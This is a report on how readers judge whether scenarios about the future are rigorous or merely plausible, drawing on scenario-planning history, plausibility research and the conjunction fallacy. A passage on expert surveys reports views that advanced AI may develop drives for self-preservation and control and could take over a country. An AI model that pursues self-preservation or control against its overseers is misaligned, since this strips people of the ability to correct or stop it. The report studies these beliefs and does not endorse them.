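# How audiences tell rigorous speculative scenarios apart from implausible ones

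## What separates a rigorous scenario from an implausible one?

A scenario is a connected account of how a future could come about. American military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, large companies took up the method around 1970, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to describe how advanced systems could do serious harm. Readers usually encounter a scenario long before anyone can know whether it was right, so they have to judge it in other ways, such as by the evidence for each step, how well it fits what they already know, or how well the story is told. These criteria can lead to different judgments of the same scenario.

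The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant an outline of plot, scenery and stage directions. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, borrowed it for his hypothetical paths to war, reportedly because it suggested storytelling more than forecasting. Scholars have complained ever since that nobody agrees on what it means. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found the complaint exaggerated. In its composite definition, a scenario looks to the future, deals with external forces, takes the form of a story, is possible and plausible, and belongs to a systematically prepared set of alternatives. The definition does not require evidence for each step of the story.

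### Possible, plausible, probable, preferred

In one five-year scenario for a bakery on a village high street, a supermarket opens on the bypass, weekday trade falls, the landlord raises the rent when the lease ends, and the baker retires early. A forecast about the same shop would be "there is a 20% chance that the bakery will have closed by 31 December 2031". Anyone can score the forecast later because it has a date and a probability. The scenario gives reasons and an order of events, which the forecast lacks, but nobody can score it until someone adds dates and probabilities.

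Futurists sort ideas about the future into classes. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) draws these as nested cones that widen from the present. Possible futures might happen, given knowledge we do not yet have. For example, every kitchen in the village might get a machine that makes fresh loaves using chemistry still to be discovered. Plausible futures, such as the supermarket story, could happen on our current understanding of the world. Probable futures are likely, usually because they continue a trend. In one, the bakery is still there and a loaf costs more. Preferred futures are those that people think should happen. The villagers may want the apprentice to take over and open a café, and that wish can be anything from probable to outlandish.

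Voros treats all these labels as subjective judgments that people make in the present and that change over time. The Apollo 11 Moon landing was once "preposterous" and passed through most of the other classes before it happened. Someone who calls a scenario implausible is therefore partly reporting what they knew at the time.

The philosopher Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, distinguishes seven levels: logically possible, physically possible, technically possible, feasible, plausible, probable and real. His example of something feasible but not plausible is public transport by horse-drawn bus, which existed in the past but which nobody would call plausible today. For Nordmann, a plausible scenario must be feasible and also easy enough to imagine that we would not be terribly surprised if it came about. The second condition depends on the person imagining as much as on the world, which may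 help explain why the term has been so hard to define. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no consensus on its meaning, although writers on scenarios treat plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for a good scenario.

### The dispute over probabilities

Scenario planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the disagreement to the first corporate projects. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities, while Pierre Wack's team at Royal Dutch Shell wrote two futures for the oil market without assigning any. Wack's approach prevailed, and Wilson later adopted it.

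Wack's followers fear that if scenarios are given probabilities, managers will prepare for the most likely one and neglect the rest, although the least likely may be the most dangerous. They also say that numbers make the estimates look more precise than they are, and that teams who can agree on a plausible story rarely agree on its odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, that assigning probabilities requires listing all the possibilities in advance, while surprises come from possibilities nobody thought to list.

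Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used probabilities, replies that managers typically do not treat scenarios equally anyway, but drift towards the ones that suit the company's culture or hopes. He argues that assigning probabilities makes people explain their reasoning and exposes hidden assumptions. He means Bayesian probabilities, which are degrees of belief that people revise as they learn more.

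In the method he used at the Battelle research institute, analysts chose up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes, and gave each outcome a starting probability. Experts then judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the probability of the others, and software adjusted the probabilities and grouped the outcomes into scenarios. In the village, someone might start with a 20% chance that the bakery closes and raise it to 50% if the supermarket opens, and a critic could then ask why the figure is 50% rather than 30%.

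Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice and allow more ways of combining them. Whether to include probabilities depends largely on the scenario's purpose. A planner who wants executives to think more widely has good reason to leave them out, but a citizen reading about a catastrophe needs some idea of likelihood to know how much to worry. It also has to be clear whether a probability applies to a single event or the whole story, because a story can never be more probable than any one of its steps. For example, "the bakery closes" may deserve 20%, while the full story of supermarket, rent and early retirement deserves far less.

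Evidence also suggests that people still consider likelihood when asked what is "plausible". Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 English-speaking graduates diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, along with the current figures. They asked one group for "probable" high and low future values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £100,000 or less in the "probable" and "plausible" groups and at least £174,000 in the "surprising" group. The "plausible" group gave a slightly wider range than the "probable" group for house prices, but their ranges did not reliably differ for COVID-19 deaths.

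The participants were lay people working alone online for about twenty minutes, in conditions very different from a Shell workshop. That weakens the result as a test of scenario planning, but such people do resemble the readers of a published scenario. The experiment measured ranges of guesses, not how likely readers think a story is. Still, an author who writes "plausible, not probable" should not assume that readers will understand the distinction.

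### Plausible inside an assumed world

Suppose someone writes that most bakeries will close in a village where every kitchen has a bread machine of the kind described above. The inference is hard to fault. The only doubtful part is the premise that every kitchen has such a machine, which the writer passes over quickly.

Nordmann uses the term "plausibility squared" because readers of a scenario about the future have two judgments to make: whether an event is plausible in the invented world, and whether that world is a plausible successor to ours. A novelist only has to satisfy the first. A scenario can pass one test and fail the other. If machines could read minds, police would quite plausibly arrest people before they committed crimes, but mind-reading machines are a daring assumption. A world in climate catastrophe is quite plausible, but Nordmann finds it extremely implausible that its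 inhabitants would hang huge mirrors between the earth and the sun.

If we could put numbers on both judgments, how likely the assumed world is and how likely the event is within it, we would multiply them. An event with a 90% chance in a world that has a 10% chance of coming about has a 9% chance of happening that way. A reader absorbed in the story will tend to think of the 90%. Nordmann sees no established index that combines the two judgments, so he asks authors either to flag every relevant difference between the assumed world and ours or to avoid such claims.

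He prefers the second course. He argues that anyone judging whether such a claim is plausible must first restate it as a claim about trends already under way, and he suspects that few claims would hold up when restated this way. In his view, policy advice can do without them by diagnosing present ills and comparing designs for a better world. That seems right for choosing goals but is less convincing for warnings, which are claims about what may happen. A rule that admits only continuations of present trends would exclude a warning about a real break with the past. His demand that authors flag their assumptions is easier to accept, and readers can check whether a scenario meets it.

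### Rigour, plausibility and accuracy

In this report, a rigorous scenario is one in which each step rests on evidence or argument that a reader can inspect. A cinematic scenario persuades through drama, imagery or a familiar plot and gives little support for its steps. A scenario can fit either definition whether or not it comes true.

A careful scenario can fail while a baseless one comes true. The writer of the supermarket story could have found the planning application, checked when the lease ends, and collected sales figures from three villages where a supermarket had opened, and the council could still refuse permission and the bakery thrive. In the next village, a customer could announce that the bakery there is cursed and will be gone by Christmas, and an oven fire could close it in November. Nordmann's ladder allows for this, since his category of the real includes much that once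 appeared improbable or even implausible.

One outcome is therefore weak evidence of how good the reasoning was. In forecasting, a base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. If 20 of 100 similar village bakeries closed within five years, the base rate is 20%, which is a sensible starting estimate before hearing any story. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so it cannot be judged from a single scenario.

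Plausibility also differs from rigour, although some practitioners treat them as the same. Spaniol and Rowland note that Intuitive Logics, the most prominent school of scenario planning, values plausibility as a measure of rigour. But plausibility depends partly on how easily a reader can imagine the scenario. Readers can easily picture a machine uprising that follows the plot of a well-known film, whatever the evidence for it, while a well-argued account of an unfamiliar danger may strike them as absurd. Emotional impact is different from both, since a story can frighten a reader who thinks it impossible.

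### Telling good from bad, and merely believing more

Whether readers can recognise rigour is a question about two separate quantities. Discrimination is how much more often a reader accepts well-grounded scenarios than poorly grounded ones. The acceptance threshold is how readily the reader accepts scenarios of any kind, and a low threshold means that little is needed. Give two people the same twenty scenarios, ten well grounded and ten baseless:

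| Reader | Well-grounded scenarios accepted | Baseless scenarios accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| Wary | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 |

The trusting reader accepts far more good scenarios than the skeptical reader, but also far more baseless ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is the same for both readers, so the trusting reader is more willing to believe scenarios but no better at telling good ones from baseless ones.

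Signal detection theory, which psychologists now apply to true and false news, separates people's ability to tell true from false from their threshold for believing. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) count accepting a true statement as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm. People who discriminate poorlyVproduce false alarms and also miss truths, while people with a low threshold produce false alarms but also many hits. One quantity can change without the other. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues found that hurried people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones but no more or less inclined to believe headlines in general.

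Now suppose that a documentary about AI turns the wary reader into the trusting one. Acceptance of well-grounded scenarios rises from 3 to 8, and acceptance of baseless ones rises by just as much. A researcher who tests only the well-grounded scenarios may wrongly conclude that the film taught people to recognise serious risks. A study that measures only a rise in concern has the same defect, because concern would also rise if the audience had become easier to alarm.

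Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, describe a study in which people who had watched a short video about a manipulative technique became better at naming it in statements that used it. The study included no statements free of manipulation, so it could not show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation where there was none. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend designs that measure how well people distinguish true content from false.

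Even the simple gap is a rough measure. Higham and colleagues modelled raters who used a seven-point scale and whose ability to tell true news from fake never changed. The gap between their average ratings for the two still grew from about 1.0 to 2.2 when they favoured the ends of the scale over the middle. The two readers in the table show a milder version of the problem. The usual signal detection formula assumes that the apparent credibility of each kind of scenario follows a bell curve, and measures the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. By that measure, the wary reader scores slightly higher than the trusting one, at 0.76 against 0.59.

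When researchers apply these methods to scenarios instead of news, they can't yet check whether a scenario about 2035 is true, as they can with a headline. They have to decide beforehand, and independently of the readers, which scenarios are well grounded. They also have to allow for what Hubeny and colleagues call myside bias, a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own views. People already worried about AI may accept alarming scenarios whether or not they are well grounded, and people who aren't worried may do the same with reassuring ones. A fair test would therefore include both well-grounded and baseless examples of alarming and reassuring scenarios.

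## How do people judge whether a future is plausible?

Readers judge a story about the future largely by what they already believe about how things happen. Psychologists have studied these judgments mainly with very short stories about everyday events. Their findings explain a good deal about how people respond to longer scenarios, but less about how they respond to futures unlike anything they have experienced.

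### Fit with prior knowledge

If a supermarket opens outside a village in a short story, most readers would probably find it more plausible that the village bakery then loses trade than that its oven breaks down, although ovens break down often enough. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, explain such differences by how well a story fits the reader's prior knowledge. In their account, the reader first works out how the events might be connected and then assesses the connection. It seems plausible if several separate pieces of knowledge support it (corroboration), if it needs no convoluted explanation (complexity), and if the reader does not have to invent things the story never mentions (conjecture). Most people know several reasons why a supermarket would take a bakery's customers, but they have to invent a link to the broken oven, such as builders damaging a power line.

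When people in experiments rated the plausibility of sentence pairs, they seem to have judged the strength of the connection more than the likelihood of the event. They rated each pair from 0 (not at all plausible) to 10. One set of pairs began with "The dress snagged on a nail". Pairs with a causal link, such as "The silk ripped", averaged 7.8. Pairs that added an attribute ("The silk was priceless") averaged 5.5, pairs in which one event followed another ("The silk glittered") averaged 4.2, and pairs of unrelated events ("The silk shrank") averaged 2.0. Likelihood doesn't obviously explain why ripping would seem more plausible than glittering, since silk often glitters and many snags leave no tear.

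Connell and Keane also wrote a computer program that makes the same kind of judgment. Given "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled", it searches a store of everyday facts for every route that could lead to the hounds growling. For example, they might be hunting the fox, in pain, or growling at another animal that the text doesn't mention. More routes raise the plausibility score, while longer or hypothetical routes lower it. With four routes of three conditions each, the score is 7.1 out of 10. With three such routes, it is 6.5, or 6.1 if one of them is hypothetical.

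Across 60 sentence pairs, the program's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 and accounted for about 60% of the variation in those ratings. This supports the theory well, but only for two-sentence stories. Connell and Keane see no obstacle in principle to longer texts, but they did not test any.

In the causal pairs, more than half of the program's routes relied on something hypothetical, but the pairs still scored highest because there were so many routes. A story can therefore seem plausible even when many of the ways it could happen are guesswork. The theory also counts vicarious experience as prior knowledge and does not require that knowledge to be true. This would explain why a machine uprising familiar from films can seem plausible.

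### Stories with many steps

Readers of a published scenario may have to follow a long chain of developments. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) describes how people handle such chains. In this model, a surprise prompts people to build a story that leads from a starting state to the state they need to explain. They imagine each transition in turn and consider whether the known causes would bring it about. If not, they feel a mental strain and try to relieve it by gathering information, doubting the data that doesn't fit, adding an assumption or extending the story. If the strain becomes too great, they drop the story and look for another.

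People stop questioning a story once it feels plausible enough. A reader of the bakery scenario might doubt that the baker would retire early, think of a reason the author never gave, such as a bad back, and read on.

Connell and Keane count the ways in which events could be connected, while Klein and colleagues look at the effort of imagining a transition and of explaining away facts that do not fit. Klein and colleagues use the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose captain had to decide in 1988 whether an aircraft was an airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. Some data conflicted with each story. The captain found the conflicts harder to explain away in the airliner story and rejected it, and the ship shot down an Iranian airliner. People can therefore reject even a familiar explanation, such as an airliner, in favor of a false one that takes less effort to believe.

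Klein and colleagues built the model from 23 cases selected from a convenience sample of 73. One team member read the accounts, imagined himself in the protagonist's place and worked out a general pattern. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it does not test one, and another reader might have found a different pattern in the same cases.

Most of the cases also concern events that had already happened, so they are limited evidence of how people judge the future. Someone who misreads an emergency keeps running into facts that do not fit, and Klein and colleagues describe how these can accumulate until the person abandons the story. Events cannot yet contradict a scenario about 2035, so its readers can find facts that do not fit only by drawing on what they already know or look up.

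### How explanations change the judgment

If plausibility depends on connections, people should find a strange story more plausible once they have thought of a connection, even without new evidence. Connell tested this with 36 students in *Making the Implausible Plausible*. Each story was a pair of unrelated events, such as "The surgeon performed the operation. The candle flickered." One group only judged whether each story was plausible, and accepted 31% of them. A second group first wrote down how much time passed between the events, and accepted 42%. A third group first wrote down why the second event happened, and accepted 65%.

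Another 36 students rated the same stories from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.5 without a question, 5.0 after the question about timing and 5.2 after the question about causes. Ordinary causal stories had averaged 7.8 in the earlier experiments, so people still rated a forced connection below a natural one. Because Connell used only unrelated events, the experiments cannot show whether explaining a story makes people better or worse at telling sound connections from unsound ones.

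An experiment with AI-written arguments comes closer to answering that question. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and chose one correct and one wrong answer to each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote one argument for the plausibility of each answer and one against it. The arguments described circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, for example that people who share a home may have little privacy in the bedroom, but added no facts about the case.

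Human raters then scored each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments, giving 3,000 ratings in all. For comparison, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. These are the averages for the 50 questions about social situations:

| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
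| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", people infer that it is no more than plausible. Every kind of argument also narrowed the gap in plausibility between correct and wrong answers. On the 50 general-knowledge questions, the gap shrank from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46.

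This suggests that arguments can weaken discrimination as well as shift belief. However, Higham and colleagues showed that a gap between average ratings is a rough measure of discrimination, and some of the change may reflect differences between the two sets of raters. The questions were also about everyday matters, with which people have a lifetime of experience. Readers of a scenario about advanced AI know far less about the subject, so they may depend more on the author's arguments.

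In *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) proposes that people who took no part in writing an energy scenario decide whether to take it seriously based on the story and its internal structure, how credible its sources and methods seem, and their own worldview and thinking style. Schmidt-Scheele treats perceived plausibility as necessary, but not sufficient, for a scenario to be used.

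Schmidt-Scheele's *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020) adds an experimental test of key hypotheses and explains how plausibility assessments vary across scenario methods. How plausible people find a scenario may therefore depend on the method used to build it as well as the future it describes.

In *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, Braunreiter (2023) found that executives at Swiss energy companies often rely on a small set of the many published scenarios, partly because they know the publisher and its style of reporting. Reputation can be a sensible guide if the publisher has a good record, but relying on it makes it easy to overlook unfamiliar futures described by authors the reader doesn't know.

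### How the public and experts judge AI futures

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) asked 32 members of the public to discuss the opportunities, risks and plausibility of five AI futures. The research company Thinks recruited the participants in three places, and each took part in two workshops, the first in person and the second online (GO-Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2024). They worked from summaries of the scenarios, which officials had built by combining uncertain factors such as the capability and safety of AI systems.

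| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Participants' verdict on plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable but unpredictable open-source models lead to accidents and misuse | Largely plausible; some felt it was already starting to happen |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs and face a public backlash | Inevitable; a few saw only the teething problems of a new technology |
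| AI "Wild West" | Many developers run moderately capable systems, and malicious use spreads | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates AI badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general systems spread fast, and one may be too general to evaluate fully | Mixed; some found it quite plausible given the pace of development |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves more slowly than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | Divided; some recalled earlier hype, others expected society to keep pushing AI forward |

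The reasons people gave fit the idea that they compare a future with what they know. One participant, worried about job losses, pointed out that call centres were already closing. Those who thought AI might disappoint remembered other technologies that had. The Knife's Edge scenario is further from everyday experience, and participants found its opportunities hard to picture and its risks frightening.

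People's preferences did not determine which futures they expected. They liked the "AI Disappoints" scenario best but disagreed about whether it was realistic, and they thought the job losses they feared were inevitable.

These are impressions from a small and hurried exercise, and GO-Science reports no ratings or counts for participants' verdicts. Officials designed the scenarios to stress risks, leaving out any new government policy and any largely favourable future, and facilitators reminded participants of this throughout the first workshop. Without a good future for comparison, the workshops cannot show that people find bad AI futures more plausible than good ones, although participants had voiced more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios and found risks easier to imagine than benefits.

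AI experts know far more about the technology, but many know little about the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

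Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. Only 15% of experts familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

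Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would fit Connell and Keane's theory, because someone who knows the arguments has more ways to connect today's AI with a future disaster. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it and work on its safety. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single AI safety fellowship, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Experts also didn't need the technical term to find the idea plausible, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

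Field also tried to change the experts' views by giving each of them one of four short passages to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. With 87 people left at that stage, or roughly 22 per passage, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

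Prior knowledge can also count against a scenario. In the written objections, one expert complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others distrusted forecasts that extend a trend and recalled earlier predictions of that sort. They evidently compared the scenario with past cases, but not the ones an AI safety researcher might choose.

### Events without precedent

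People seem to judge whether a future is plausible largely by how well it fits what they already know, along with how much they trust the source and which arguments they happen to encounter. Fit with prior knowledge is a sensible guide when most events resemble earlier ones, but it works badly for unprecedented events, because accurate knowledge of the past can make a real danger seem absurd.

Air France flight 447, one of the cases that Klein and colleagues studied, shows how this can happen. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and so did the safeguards that normally prevented a stall. The junior pilot at the controls apparently believed that the plane could not stall and kept climbing. At very low speed the stall warning stopped, presumably to keep it from sounding while a plane is taxiing. When the crew lowered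 the nose to gain speed, which was the right response, the warning started again and confused them. The plane stalled and fell into the ocean.

According to Klein and colleagues, nobody had imagined that a jetliner could fly so slowly. In all previous experience, a plane at that speed was on the ground. Other accounts put more weight on the pilot's training.

Precedent can also make people underestimate gradual change. AEI's *Hits and Misses* describes how solar power grew far faster than the International Energy Agency's scenarios projected, and attributes the error to a failure to imagine rapid technical and economic progress. The participants in the British workshops who expected AI to disappoint reasoned from earlier waves of hype, which have so far been a poor guide. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the original set, cites estimates that the length of software tasks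 leading models could complete alone about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A slowdown before 2030 remains possible, and two of the five new scenarios describe one. The update gives no likelihoods for the scenarios, so readers have to judge those themselves.

Most stories with no precedent are wrong, so readers should not trust a scenario more because it seems implausible. But a well-founded warning about something new can fit past experience as badly as a baseless fantasy does, and then fit does not help readers tell them apart. People can look beyond the familiar when asked to, as Derbyshire and colleagues found when they asked for "surprising" house prices. However, considering more possibilities does not help them judge which ones deserve attention.

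A more promising approach is to look for precedents for the steps instead of the outcome. The argument for instrumental convergence works this way. No AI system has ever taken control of a country, but people are familiar with the idea that almost any goal is harder to achieve if others can stop you. A reader can then look for evidence of whether the same holds for AI systems. However, a familiar-looking chain of steps can also make nonsense seem plausible. Connell's students became more willing to believe that a candle flickered after an operation once they had thought of a reason, whether or not the reason was true.

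## Why can added detail make a story seem more likely?

Every step an author adds to a scenario is one more thing that has to happen, so a longer story cannot be more likely than a shorter version of itself. Yet readers often find the longer story more likely. For example, "The village bakery will close" sounds like a guess, while a story with a supermarket, a rent rise and a tired baker sounds like something that could happen. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and they still disagree about how often it is a mistake.

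### The conjunction rule

The probability that two events A and B both happen is never greater than the probability that A happens, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. If the next five years in the village could go in 100 equally likely ways, and the bakery closes in 20 of them and a supermarket opens in 12 of those 20, then the probability that the bakery closes is 20% and the probability that it closes and a supermarket opens is 12%.

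The exact probability that both events happen is P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A, here 20% × 60% = 12%. People sometimes multiply the two separate probabilities instead, and Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, present the conjunction rule as a consequence of doing so. That shortcut works only for independent events, where one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. A supermarket makes the bakery's closure more likely, so the shortcut would give the wrong answer here. The conjunction rule holds whether or not the events are independent.

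Someone who judges A and B together to be more probable than A alone commits the conjunction fallacy. Their two judgments cannot both be right, but this does not establish what either probability should be.

### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

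Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness. People judge how probable something is by how well it matches a picture they have in mind, and Linda matches most people's picture of a feminist bank teller better than their picture of a bank teller. A fitting detail improves the match, even though there are fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, their average rankings were almost identical to the rankings by probability. When the researchers described her only as "a 31-year-old woman", nearly everyone judged "feminist bank teller" to be no more probable than "bank teller".

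Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung would probably have. On average, 91% ranked a typical and an unusual symptom together, such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis, as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped when the two statements about Linda were easy to compare. In that comparison, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy.

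A causal link between two events can have the same effect as a good match. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a health survey had randomly picked Mr F. from the men of British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the longer statement. When the longer statement instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with a different man being over 55, only 29% made the error, although each event was as likely as before.

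Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Another group read about a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by how likely they were. One was that he "killed one of his employees". Other students had a slightly different list, which said he did so "to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, the students given the motive ranked the killing as more likely. Yet the motive rules out revenge, self-defence and every other reason, so it can only reduce the probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive raises people's estimates if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted.

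Their experiment with forecasters comes closest to the situation of someone reading a scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

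The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that it is more natural to ask how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. The high answer to the first question raises the answer to the second. A pair of statements about oil gave a similar but weaker result. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of that fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%.

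Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none made contradictory judgments. Tversky and Kahneman call such a difference between groups a conjunction error, and reserve "fallacy" for errors people make when they compare the two statements directly.

### Did people misread the question?

Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the popular answer that the second is more likely breaks no rule of probability. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, examined four of the 1983 tasks and found in their first experiment that people most often read the shorter statement in a way that meant they had not committed the fallacy.

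Tversky and Kahneman had considered this reading. They asked 119 students to rate each statement on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between them, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. They also reworded the shorter statement to make clear that Linda might or might not be a feminist, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. Of the 62 physicians they asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have. Misreading probably explains some of the answers about Linda, but it does not explain the physicians' error.

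The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig raised a different objection, that people reason much better about counts than about the probability of a single case. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did so. The figure fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

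In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's 1999 study, the effect disappeared when people estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description. But each person saw both descriptions, and Kahneman and Tversky had argued in a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer that this gives people a strong hint about the rule. When they asked separate groups for counts, the group that estimated "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher number than the group that estimated "bank tellers".

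Hertwig blamed the word "and", which can include people who fit only one of two descriptions. An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, covers everyone who is either. In Munich, he asked groups of students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. The average answers were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

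Kahneman and Hertwig then designed three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compares the phrases "bank tellers and feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". The second is clumsy, but Hertwig thought nobody would take it to mean people who were either bank tellers or feminists. Separate groups each saw one phrase and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. They did the same for James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, who might be an artist but probably not a Republican. The experiments differed in how many other descriptions, known as filler items, people also judged.

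Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people whom they recruited online. They registered their plan in advance and used no filler items. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 from all four experiments:

| Experiment | Filler items | Linda: bank tellers | "and feminists" | "and are feminists" | James: Republicans | "and artists" | "and are artists" |
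|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 1 | 25 | 40 | 40 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| 2001, second | 0 | 21 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 43 | 20 |
| 2001, third | 5 | 14 | 26 | 23 | 13 | 23 | 21 |
| 2021 replication | 0 | 10 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 16 |

The first and third experiments counted against Hertwig's position, because the clearer phrase produced the same results as the ambiguous one. In the second experiment, which had no filler items, the effect disappeared only for the clearer phrase. This result counted against Kahneman's position, and he called it a complete surprise.

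The two men interpreted this differently. Hertwig pointed out that the five filler items had lowered the estimates for "bank tellers" and hardly changed those for the combination, so a researcher could produce or remove the effect by choosing the fillers. Kahneman suggested that people who judge one item alone look closely at the words, while people who compare several items rely on resemblance. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override their sense of resemblance.

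The 2021 replication weakens Hertwig's case further. It used the conditions under which the clearer phrase had previously removed the effect, but the effect was just as large with that phrase. For Linda, the difference was about half a standard deviation with either wording. For James, there was no effect, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction.

Chandrashekar and colleagues' explanation draws on earlier research, which found that the effect is strongest when a very likely detail joins a very unlikely one. People thought 58 in 100 women like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 in 100 men like James would be artists. They also thought it less unusual for James to be a Republican than for Linda to be a bank teller. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs its own test, but it fits Tversky and Kahneman's theory. It also implies that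 a detail must fit the reader's expectations well to make a story seem more likely.

### How common the error is

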